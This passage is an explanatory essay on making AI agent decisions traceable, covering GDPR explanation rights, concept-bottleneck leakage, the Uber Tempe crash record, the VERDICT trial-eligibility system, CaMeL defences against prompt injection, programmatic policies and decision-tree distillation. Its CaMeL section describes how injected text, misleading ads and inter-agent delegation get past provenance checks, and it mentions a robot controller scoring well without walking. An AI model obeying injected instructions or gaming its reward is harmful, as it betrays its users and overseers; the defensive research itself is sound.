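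Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", much as US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

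The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure. The Court also held that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even a complete dump of a neural network's weights would therefore fail. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

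The Court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. An event log can't show this, just as it can't show whether the refund agent would have paid for a 45-day-old order. The log can identify the data and system version that a test of other values should start from.

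## Does dividing an agent into modules make its decisions traceable?

A log can list everything an agent read without showing which parts affected its decision. An engineer can narrow the possibilities by splitting the agent into modules and recording what passes between them. In the refund agent, one module could read the ticket, look up the order and fill in a short form with the order's number, price and age. A second module would receive only the form and set the payment.

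Write x for everything the first module receives, z for the form and a for the payment:

z = f(x)
a = g(z)

If the second module has no other input, z is a complete mediator. Once someone fixes the form, changing the ticket makes no further difference:

P(a | do(z), do(x)) = P(a | do(z))

An auditor can then locate a fault by substitution. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 80 dollars for an order that is 45 days old, and the first module's form gives the order's age as 12 days. The auditor changes the age to 45 and reruns only the second module. If it now pays nothing, the first module's misreading caused the wrong payment, but if it still pays 80 dollars, the second module is faulty too. The auditor needs to know the correct form and the correct payment, but not how either module works.

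The argument fails if the second module also sees the ticket, so that a = g(z, x). If the agent still pays 80 after the correction, the second module may have misapplied the rule to the form, or ignored the form and responded to the customer's threat. A correct payment is just as hard to interpret, because the module may have found the right age in the ticket while the form was wrong. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this direct route from input to output a bypass, and notes that removing one can make a model's predictions substantially worse, so designers have a reason to keep it.

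### When a field carries more than its label

Even without a bypass, the two-part structure can mislead. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in concept bottleneck models, which have the same structure. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one network that labels an input with concepts people can understand and another that predicts the answer from those concepts. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and the answer would be the species.

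The first network often passes on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. That probability can carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the refund form has a field for how likely it is that the goods arrived damaged. Among customers whose goods were damaged, the first module writes 0.8 for those who make threats and 0.9 for the rest. The second module has learned to pay at 0.8 and to refer the case to a clerk at 0.9. If past payments depended on threats, training can produce this without anyone intending it, because it rewards any difference in the score that helps predict payment.

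*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities add once the yes-or-no labels are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the yes-or-no label, ĉ is the probability, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the refund example, someone who knows only that the goods were damaged has even odds of guessing correctly whether the agent pays, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Also knowing the score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

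The form is still a complete mediator, since the threat affects the payment only through the score. The causal diagram is therefore correct, although the variable is misnamed. An auditor who changes the score from 0.8 to 0.9 will see the payment stop, and may conclude that the agent is sensitive to small differences in damage.

Checking that the concept labels are accurate does not rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It proposes a test that predicts the answer from only the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If that works better with the learned concepts than with the true ones, the learned concepts carry extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain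 no information about the images, so a model that relied on their meaning could only guess, and would be right 10 per cent of the time on a task with ten classes. In the paper's leakage tests, its proposed model showed no sign of leaking, but another design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second part reads continuous scores.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017. ECBM scored so low because it has a side path that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

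Designers can stop the decimals from carrying a code by rounding each score to yes or no, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. The rounded answer can still be false. If a threat leads the first module to write "damaged: yes" about an intact lamp, the second module will pay, and the form will record damage as the reason for the payment.

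### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Unlike newer driving models that write out their reasoning, the car passed labels and predicted paths from one stage of its software to the next. The perception stage labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The next stage predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions, and the planning stage steered and braked accordingly. The recorded data included these outputs:

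| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
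| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

To explain the predicted paths, the investigators needed to know both the labels and a design rule that made the software discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Because of this rule, the software kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object, either standing still or moving with the traffic.

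This points to two possible corrections. If the perception stage had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, the next stage might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. If the software had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, as Uber's later version does, it might have detected the crossing despite the wrong labels. Investigators would have to make each correction separately and rerun the later stages to find out whether either would have been enough. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but Uber had changed several stages by then, so this doesn't show which change mattered.

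The record is more informative about the braking. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the suppression began, avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the software was allowed to use, so removing the suppression alone would not have stopped the car in time. The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

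Part of the explanation lay outside the modules. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A separate camera facing into the car recorded where the operator was looking. Investigators could also check the recorded speed and motion against data from Volvo's own control units, but those units had no record of the labels.

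The timeline also doesn't show why the perception stage assigned each label. The NTSB attributes the failure to a design that didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains why the stage never assigned the label "pedestrian", but not why it switched to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact.

### VERDICT: a solver makes the decision

In Uber's car, investigators had to work out how the later stages used the labels. A designer can make that step exact by giving it to a program with known logic. VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, does this. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how it works:

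1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula.
2. A language model looks in the patient's record for each condition in the formula. It marks the value as observed, filled in under a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.
3. A solver, an ordinary program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold together, makes the decision. If some choice of the unresolved values would make the patient eligible, it declares the patient eligible and lists those values as assumptions.
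4. The solver finds the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of values whose change would reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts the result into words but cannot change the decision.

The central theorem concerns the fourth step. Let d be the decision for a case x, δ its pivotal conditions, and CF(x, δ) the same case with those conditions changed. If d′ is the decision for CF(x, δ), then

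d′ ≠ d

Suppose a refund requires that the goods arrived damaged and that the order is at most 30 days old. A refund for a damaged lamp ordered 45 days ago is refused, and the age is pivotal because changing it to 30 days would reverse the decision. Changing it to 60 days would also make "45 days" false but would not reverse the decision, so the theorem requires a change to a value that meets the rule. VERDICT's solver supplies such a value.

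The theorem assumes that the solver is correct and that the criteria can be met. Its most important limit is that it applies only to the completed form, not to the text from which the form was filled in. If the language model misread the patient's record, changing the pivotal conditions will reverse the decision on the form but may not reverse the decision for the actual patient.

The researchers turned the theorem into a test for systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. They took patients whom a system had rejected, edited their records to remove the stated reasons, and ran the system again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0 per cent of cases and the worst in 26.6 per cent. Some of the unchanged decisions may be due to bad edits, since a clinician found only about 80 per cent of a sample of the edits valid. These rates are also not directly comparable with the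 theorem's 100 per cent, because the theorem starts from a completed form, whereas these systems had to read an edited record.

Another experiment in the same work shows why the side path matters. The researchers gave language models a correct, completed form, with the policy for missing data already applied to each condition, but the models could still see the patient's record. The models departed from the decision the policy required in 19 to 29 per cent of cases. They may have reasoned badly from the form or let the record override it, and the result doesn't show which.

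Using a solver did not make VERDICT less accurate. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT built on GPT-4.1 matched the reference answer in 90.2 per cent of cases, against 87.9 per cent for the best system without a solver. A panel of five GPT-5 judges produced the reference answers, and a clinician checked a sample. On 363 pairs from TREC 2021, a benchmark with human judgements, VERDICT scored 83.8 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Another system with a solver scored about 73 per cent, so a solver alone doesn't guarantee good decisions.

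VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark on 59 of those 363 pairs. Because the form separates reading from deciding, the researchers could trace each disagreement to its source:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT and the benchmark treated missing information differently | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The language model misinterpreted the text | 10 |
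| VERDICT enforced criteria that nobody could decide from the patient's record | 3 |
| The trial's description lacked its inclusion criteria | 1 |

Most of the disagreements came from filling gaps in the evidence, and none came from the solver's logic. When VERDICT fills a gap, the form at least shows that it made an assumption. In one example, VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blocked lung arteries, meaning that nothing on record ruled him out. The record confirmed only that he was old enough, and VERDICT listed 12 items for the clinic to check.

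The list of assumptions can include some that did not cause the decision. If observed evidence already satisfies a criterion that can be met in several ways, the solver still assigns values to the unused alternatives, and those values appear in the list even though changing them would not affect the decision.

The language model's reading of the patient's record is still not fully traceable. VERDICT links each observed value to a passage in the record, so a clinician can check whether the passage supports the value, but the link does not prove that the passage led the model to it. If a refund agent built this way ticked "damaged" because of the customer's threat, it could still cite the sentence about the broken lamp, and the theorem would hold for the resulting form.

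### CaMeL: recording where every value came from

VERDICT's designers knew in advance what kind of decision it would make, but a general assistant receives requests that need different steps each time. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write a new pipeline for every request. It is meant to defend against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in a text it reads, such as an email.

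Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how CaMeL divides the work. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and can only return values, because it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which values it derived from which others, and can block a tool call if its inputs came from a disallowed source.

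Asked to handle ticket 5519 under the shop's refund rule, the planning model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(5519)
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
order  = look_up_order(number)
amount = refund_rule(order)
issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The threat can affect this payment only by affecting the order number, since no later line reads the ticket. An auditor can confirm that the side path is gone by reading five lines. *CaMeLoT* (2026) automates such checks. It analyses the program before anything runs, labels each value by its source, and gives every derived value the least trusted label among its inputs.

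These labels can overstate an influence, as the observed arrows in Zhao's graphs can. The amount carries the ticket's label because the order number came from the ticket, but any message that yields the same order number would lead to the same amount.

A missing label is more serious. Suppose the planning model writes a program that skips a check when a customer makes threats:

```
threat     = quarantined_model("Is there a threat?", ticket)
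skip_check = True
if not threat:
    skip_check = False
```

If the ticket contains a threat, the last line never runs, so "skip_check" stays true. It would have been false without the threat, but it keeps the label of a constant that the planning model wrote. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that it takes, a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified. The provenance record of such a run therefore omits a real cause.

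Garby and colleagues designed an alternative language, LLMbda, and proved a theorem that covers every program in it, including programs that a language model writes during the run. Under this theorem, changing a restricted value cannot change the probabilities of the results that someone without access to that value can see, except by preventing the run from finishing. A program can relax this restriction only through an explicit command, which an auditor can look for. The proof was checked with the proof assistant Lean, and the agent runs on the same interpreter that the theorem describes.

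CaMeL's structure makes an agent less flexible, because the planning model must commit to a program before it sees any data. If the order lookup returned a note that the order had moved to a new number, an ordinary agent could look up the new number, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if the program had provided for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with five language models, in a system where one agent delegates to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

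Those tests left out CaMeL's rules for blocking tool calls, so the full system may complete fewer tasks than they suggest. On a set of banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that switching on the rules halved CaMeL's success rate. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed 31.0 per cent of tasks.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since the planning model must anticipate what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such tasks and reports that it keeps up to 57 per cent of an undefended agent's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, with a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt the rate was 28 per cent. The adapted system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended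 agent.

The programs for these tasks are also much harder to audit. They averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for simpler tasks with ordinary tools, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran. The branch the agent follows depends on what appears on the screen. Foerster and colleagues showed that a misleading advertisement can steer the agent down a branch that the planning model wrote for another purpose. Although the program limits the agent's possible actions, untrusted data still affects which ones it takes.

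Provenance can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a sorting agent summarises the ticket and puts the summary into its instructions to the refund agent. The refund agent treats instructions as trusted, so the customer's words lose their provenance label. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this loss behind every successful prompt injection against a group of CaMeL agents. Attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts, against 12.9 per cent without CaMeL. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. It stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

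A CaMeL trace leaves two learned steps unexplained. The program shows what the agent would do with each value, but not why the planning model wrote that program rather than one that also asks for a photograph of the lamp. The trace also shows that the quarantined model returned 80412, but not how it picked that number out of the message. Even with a policy written entirely in code, something has to turn the customer's words into values the code can use. An auditor can substitute another order number to see how the payment changes, but to learn what in the message led to 80412, the auditor would have to change the message and rerun the quarantined model, or examine the model's internal computation.

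## If the policy is a program, does running it explain the action?

A programmatic policy is source code that chooses the agent's action. Suppose the shop sets its refunds with these six lines:

```
1  limit  = 30
2  queue  = "urgent" if ticket.threat else "normal"
3  amount = 0
4  if order.age <= limit:
5      amount = order.price
6  pay(amount)
```

For the broken lamp, the order is 12 days old, the price is 80 dollars and the ticket contains a threat. The program marks the ticket "urgent", finds that 12 is at most 30, sets the amount to 80 and pays it.

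To explain the payment, an auditor can compute a dynamic slice, which consists of the lines and values that a result depended on in one particular run. Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski introduced the method in 1988 to help programmers find faults. It works backwards from the result:

1. Line 6 paid the value of "amount", which line 5 had set.
2. Line 5 copied the price, 80.
3. Line 5 ran only because the test in line 4 succeeded.
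4. That test compared the age, 12, with the limit, 30, which line 1 had set.

The slice is therefore lines 1, 4, 5 and 6, with the values 80, 12 and 30. It leaves out line 2 because the payment never used the queue, and line 3 because line 5 replaced the zero that line 3 had set.

An auditor can check the slice by changing one value. If the order's age matters as the slice implies, a 45-day-old order should get nothing. Running the program with an age of 45 confirms this, because the test fails, line 5 does not run, and line 6 pays the zero from line 3. Removing the threat changes the queue to "normal" but leaves the payment at 80.

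These answers come from the same code that made the payment. Each assignment in the program is an equation in the causal model, and an intervention means editing an assignment and rerunning the program. The rerun must start from the same inputs, stored memory and random numbers as the original, and nothing may influence the action by a path outside the program.

The slice is less dependable than the rerun. For the 45-day-old order, the usual slicing method returns only lines 3 and 6, which suggests that the customer got nothing because line 3 set the amount to zero. It leaves out the order's age, which made the test on line 4 fail. Line 5 therefore never ran, and the method can only trace back from lines that ran. CaMeL's provenance labels miss "skip_check" for the same reason. A variant called relevant slicing adds any test that could have changed the result by going the other way. This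 restores line 4, so a shop needs this variant to explain its refusals.

### Searching for a program

A programmer can write a refund rule by hand, but few people could write a program that drives a racing car, so researchers let computers search for such programs.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for a program to drive a simulated car. They limited the search to a small language of arithmetic, sensor readings and if-then-else, and to a template they expected good drivers to fit. Their algorithm, NDPS, first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn more reward. It then looks for a program that chooses similar actions. After each round, the program drives a lap, and NDPS adds the situations it encountered, along with the network's choices in them, to the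 examples the next program must match. Without this step, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

The resulting accelerator program uses two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, on the sensor's scale, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. The program is short enough that the researchers could prove, for instance, that the acceleration command cannot jump by 0.49 or more if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings.

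Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies this work as a surrogate because the program imitates a network. A surrogate explains a policy that keeps acting, but here the program replaces the network as the driver. Its trace gives a causal account of the program's own driving and doesn't explain how the network drove.

Later methods do not need a network to imitate. One difficulty is that a program changes in jumps, since an "if" is either there or not, whereas a network's weights can change a little at a time. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) starts with a weighted blend of programs and trains the blend's weights together with the numbers inside the programs. An earlier method, π-PRL, trained such a blend and then kept only the most likely program. On a task in which a simulated robot runs over hurdles, discarding the other programs cut the reward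 from 250 to −849, and more training raised it only to −444.

DiPRL avoids the sudden cut by penalising uncertainty about the program during training. If p_d is the weight on the program of depth d, where depth counts nested choices, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

H is zero when one program has all the weight. The final choice discards at most a share H of the blend, so pushing H towards zero means that little is discarded. DiPRL's final program scored 724 on the hurdles. Reducing H also matters for the trace, because in a blend many programs contribute to each action and no single branch explains it.

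For balancing a pole on a moving cart, DiPRL found a program with one test:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*spin > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

If the cart is still and centred and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, the sum is −0.49 and the program pushes right. The same lean to the left gives 0.17, and the program pushes left. The program earns the maximum score of 500.

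In *Scheduling That Speaks*, the same researchers present ProRL, which schedules jobs on factory machines (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026). Its programs use five measures, such as the share of machines that are free, to choose among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". ProRL changes a program's structure at random, tunes the numbers in each variant and keeps the best. The researchers limited programs to a depth of 4 because large ones are hard to understand. They also proved, under some assumptions, that the maximum performance gap between a program and the best possible policy shrinks exponentially with depth, so the limit may reduce performance.

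### Programs written by language models

Language models can write a controller's structure, but they are poor at choosing its numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a small model write controllers, replaced the numbers with placeholders and tuned their values in simulation. Tuning raised the reward on all five tasks, for example from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 34 to 153 for making a four-legged robot walk backwards. Every final program had fewer than 35 lines.

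In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised its program after each game. In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's expected position five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. The revision also halved the distance from the target at which the paddle stopped moving, so the scores don't show which change helped. Anyone with the code could test each change by undoing it and playing again. Judged by the best game in each run, the programs did better than a network trained for 20 million steps in three of six Atari games and worse in the other three.

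The strongest results come from *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026), in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote policies for simulated environments using their source code. On 15 of 16 tasks where Codex could also test its programs, they beat networks trained purely by trial and error. Codex did not depend heavily on the source code, since its average win rate in four StarCraft battles fell only from 96 to 92 per cent without it.

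The table compares programs with neural networks on some of these tasks.

| Programs from | Task and measure | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS | Easier race track, lap time (lower is better) | 1 min 2 s | 54 s |
| NDPS | Harder race track, lap time (lower is better) | 2 min 39 s | 1 min 50 s |
| DiPRL | Finding a key and opening a door, reward | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DiPRL | Landing a spacecraft, reward | 260 | 283 |
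| DiPRL | Running over hurdles, reward | 724 | −780 |
| ProRL | 15 jobs on 15 machines, excess over best known time | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| ProRL | 100 jobs on 20 machines, excess over best known time | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | StarCraft battle with mixed units, win rate | 100% | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | StarCraft battle with marines, win rate | 85% | 95% |

Some of the networks were weak baselines. The one in the ProRL rows chose among the same five rules of thumb. A neural scheduler that builds schedules directly came within 2.7 per cent of the best known times for 50 jobs on 15 machines, compared with 5.8 per cent for ProRL. Programs also do worse than networks at fine motor control learned from fixed recordings. On nine sets of recordings of walking and running robots, Codex's policies averaged 59.9 points and the best neural method averaged 80.6.

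### Code that misleads its reader

A program's trace is exact, but someone who only reads the code can still misunderstand it. One of Bosio and colleagues' controllers catches a ball in a cup and contains this test:

```
if abs(ball_pos[0] - cup_pos[0]) > -12.071:
```

The test always succeeds because an absolute value is never negative, although it seems to make the controller act differently when the ball is far from the cup. A dynamic slice would still include the test, and a reader can discover that it makes no difference only by trying other positions or noticing the minus sign.

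The names in the code can be wrong too. The controller for a running robot comes with a note that the first eight of its 17 inputs are positions and the rest are velocities, but the code calls the fourth, fifth and sixth inputs "vel". An auditor who trusted the name would conclude that the robot's first joint responds to speed, when it responds to a position. The language model wrote the names and comments, and their meaning has no effect on how the program runs.

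Not every program is readable, either. For another running robot, Codex wrote a policy that predicts each action with a statistical formula fitted to 10,000 recorded steps. Anyone can rerun the policy with a changed input, but it has no short list of rules to inspect.

### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Verma and colleagues also tested the programs and the networks on four tracks that neither had trained on. The programs finished on all four, and the networks crashed on all four. Results like this became a common argument for programmatic policies.

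Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs could finish new tracks because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed along the track and trained new networks. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap, and about 70 to 75 per cent of those also finished each new track. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 learned to, but all four finished both new tracks. So a network can finish new tracks, although most of the networks in this test never learned to complete the track they were trained on.

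The researchers found a similar explanation in Karel, a grid world in which programs see only the cells around the agent. Earlier networks had seen the whole grid or used a more complicated design. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, a simple network that saw only the nearby cells and its own last action scored perfectly on 100-by-100 grids in four of five tasks, but almost zero in the fifth.

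Neither programs nor networks were clearly better at a parking task. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the networks solved slightly more cases on average. Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to do best where a task needs an explicit memory, such as finding the shortest path through an open maze. On that maze task, a language model wrote a standard search algorithm that solved mazes of any size, while networks failed even on the small ones. This result comes from a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

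An auditor can't assume that a readable policy will behave well in a new situation. But when a policy written as a program fails, the auditor can find the test that sent it down the wrong branch.

### Where the slice stops

These programs start from structured inputs. In Ahmed and colleagues' Atari experiments, separate software turned each picture into a list of objects with positions and speeds before the policy ran. Verma and colleagues used only numerical sensor readings and left images for later work. *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, describes robot programs that branch on what a perception system detects, so a trace of such a program begins after perception has finished.

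In the refund program, the slice stops at an age of 12 and a price of 80. As in CaMeL, the threat could still have affected the payment by influencing which order was chosen. The rerun without the threat did not test this because it kept the same order. If the threat had led a language model to pick a more expensive order, the program would have refunded that order's price, and every line of the slice would still have been correct.

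### Rules without reasons

Even with correct inputs, a slice shows which rules the program applied but not why those rules are right. The builders of expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, met this problem decades ago. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY to see which rule the program was evaluating. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to list the rules that had led to it. Like a slice, these answers were faithful because the same rules had produced the advice.

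William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he found that reciting the rules did not justify them. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work.

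Clancey also found reasons hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not state this purpose, so WHY could not show it.

With MYCIN, someone could at least ask the experts why a rule was there. When a search chooses a number, the only reason for it may be that it scored well. In one of Zhang and colleagues' StarCraft programs, certain units retreat when an enemy comes within a distance of 2.8, or within 5.7 if they have just fired. The code includes no reason for either figure. A revision history can help explain such numbers. For example, Codex lowered a walking robot's speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 after test runs in which the robot's body moved ahead of its supporting foot and the robot fell.

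A high score is also a poor justification if it measures the wrong thing. One of Ahmed and colleagues' controllers for a humanoid robot earned 473 points on a task meant to reward walking, even though the robot typically ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The task also rewarded the robot for every time step on which it stayed upright.

The shop could add a comment next to line 1 with the reason for its 30-day limit, perhaps that its supplier accepts returns for 30 days. This would help an auditor decide whether the rule still makes sense. But the comment doesn't affect what the program does. If the supplier cut the period to 14 days, the program would keep paying refunds on 20-day-old orders, and the reason in the comment would no longer be true.

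## Whose reasons does a distilled decision tree give?

A decision tree is a program made only of nested if-tests, with an action at the end of each branch. In a tree that decides refunds, one path might be "order at most 30 days old, goods damaged, refund the price". Engineers often produce such trees by distillation, which here means training the tree to copy the choices of a neural network that already performs well. If the tree then replaces the network, as the racing program did, its path is a causal account of the action. If the network keeps acting and the tree is only a surrogate, the path is a post-hoc account, because the network may have acted for other reasons.

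### How VIPER builds a tree

Many distillation methods follow VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER stores the states that come up.
2. VIPER labels each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. It weights each state by how much a wrong action could cost.
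4. It draws a sample of states in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to them.
5. The tree plays the next games. VIPER labels the new states with the network's choices, adds them to the collection and returns to step 3. After the last round it keeps the best tree.

Step 5 matters because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations the network avoids, so the network's own games contain no examples of what to do there.

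The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network then takes over, so the minimum is the value of the worst available action. Suppose winning a point in Pong counts as 1 and losing it as −1. While the ball is flying away, the network can recover from any move and still win the point, so the weight is 1 − 1 = 0. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move loses the point, so the weight is 1 − (−1) = 2.

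Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why counting how often a policy agrees with the best one is not enough. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 30, and the right end holds a prize of 29.5. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left matches it on nine of ten moves but misses the door and earns nothing, while one that always goes right matches it on only one move and earns 29.5.

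The theory behind VIPER limits how much less reward a copy can earn than the network. With enough rounds, the shortfall is very likely to be at most the episode's length times the average weighted error in training, plus a term that hardly grows with that length. DAgger, the earlier method VIPER builds on, counts all mistakes equally. Its limit can grow with the square of the episode's length, since one wrong action at a critical moment may lose all later reward. The proof for VIPER requires a smoother error measure than decision trees allow, so it motivates the method but does not strictly cover the trees VIPER produces.

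In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree won all 21 points in every test game, as the network did. The tree had 769 nodes, counting both tests and actions, while DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for the same score. The network's input was the screen image, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle from separate software.

### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a solver can check them. All four trees in the table earned the maximum reward in play.

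| Task | Nodes | What the researchers established |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | At five sampled states, how far the inputs can move before the action changes |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | After a repair, the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half and moves fast enough vertically |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves right | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics |
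| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays put | 3, with formulas as actions | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance, under a closer approximation |

The Pong checks took less than three seconds per state. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes to check a network at each of four of the same states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The last tree in the table copied a classical controller. The researchers had first trained a network for that task. It kept the pole up but did not bring it back to balance, and neither did the tree distilled from it.

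The toy Pong tree had a perfect record over 50 games, but the solver found that it could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate fixes, adding a test at the top of the tree and lengthening the paddle slightly, and the solver proved each version unbeatable. The original network did not have this flaw, though they could not tell whether it had others. The proof therefore applies only when the tree, rather than the network, plays the game.

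### When the tree and the network rely on different things

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a decision tree from a neural network that runs a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The network relieves overloaded lines by switching equipment between busbars, the metal bars that join circuits inside a substation. The tree has 100 leaves, or possible endings, and matches the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states.

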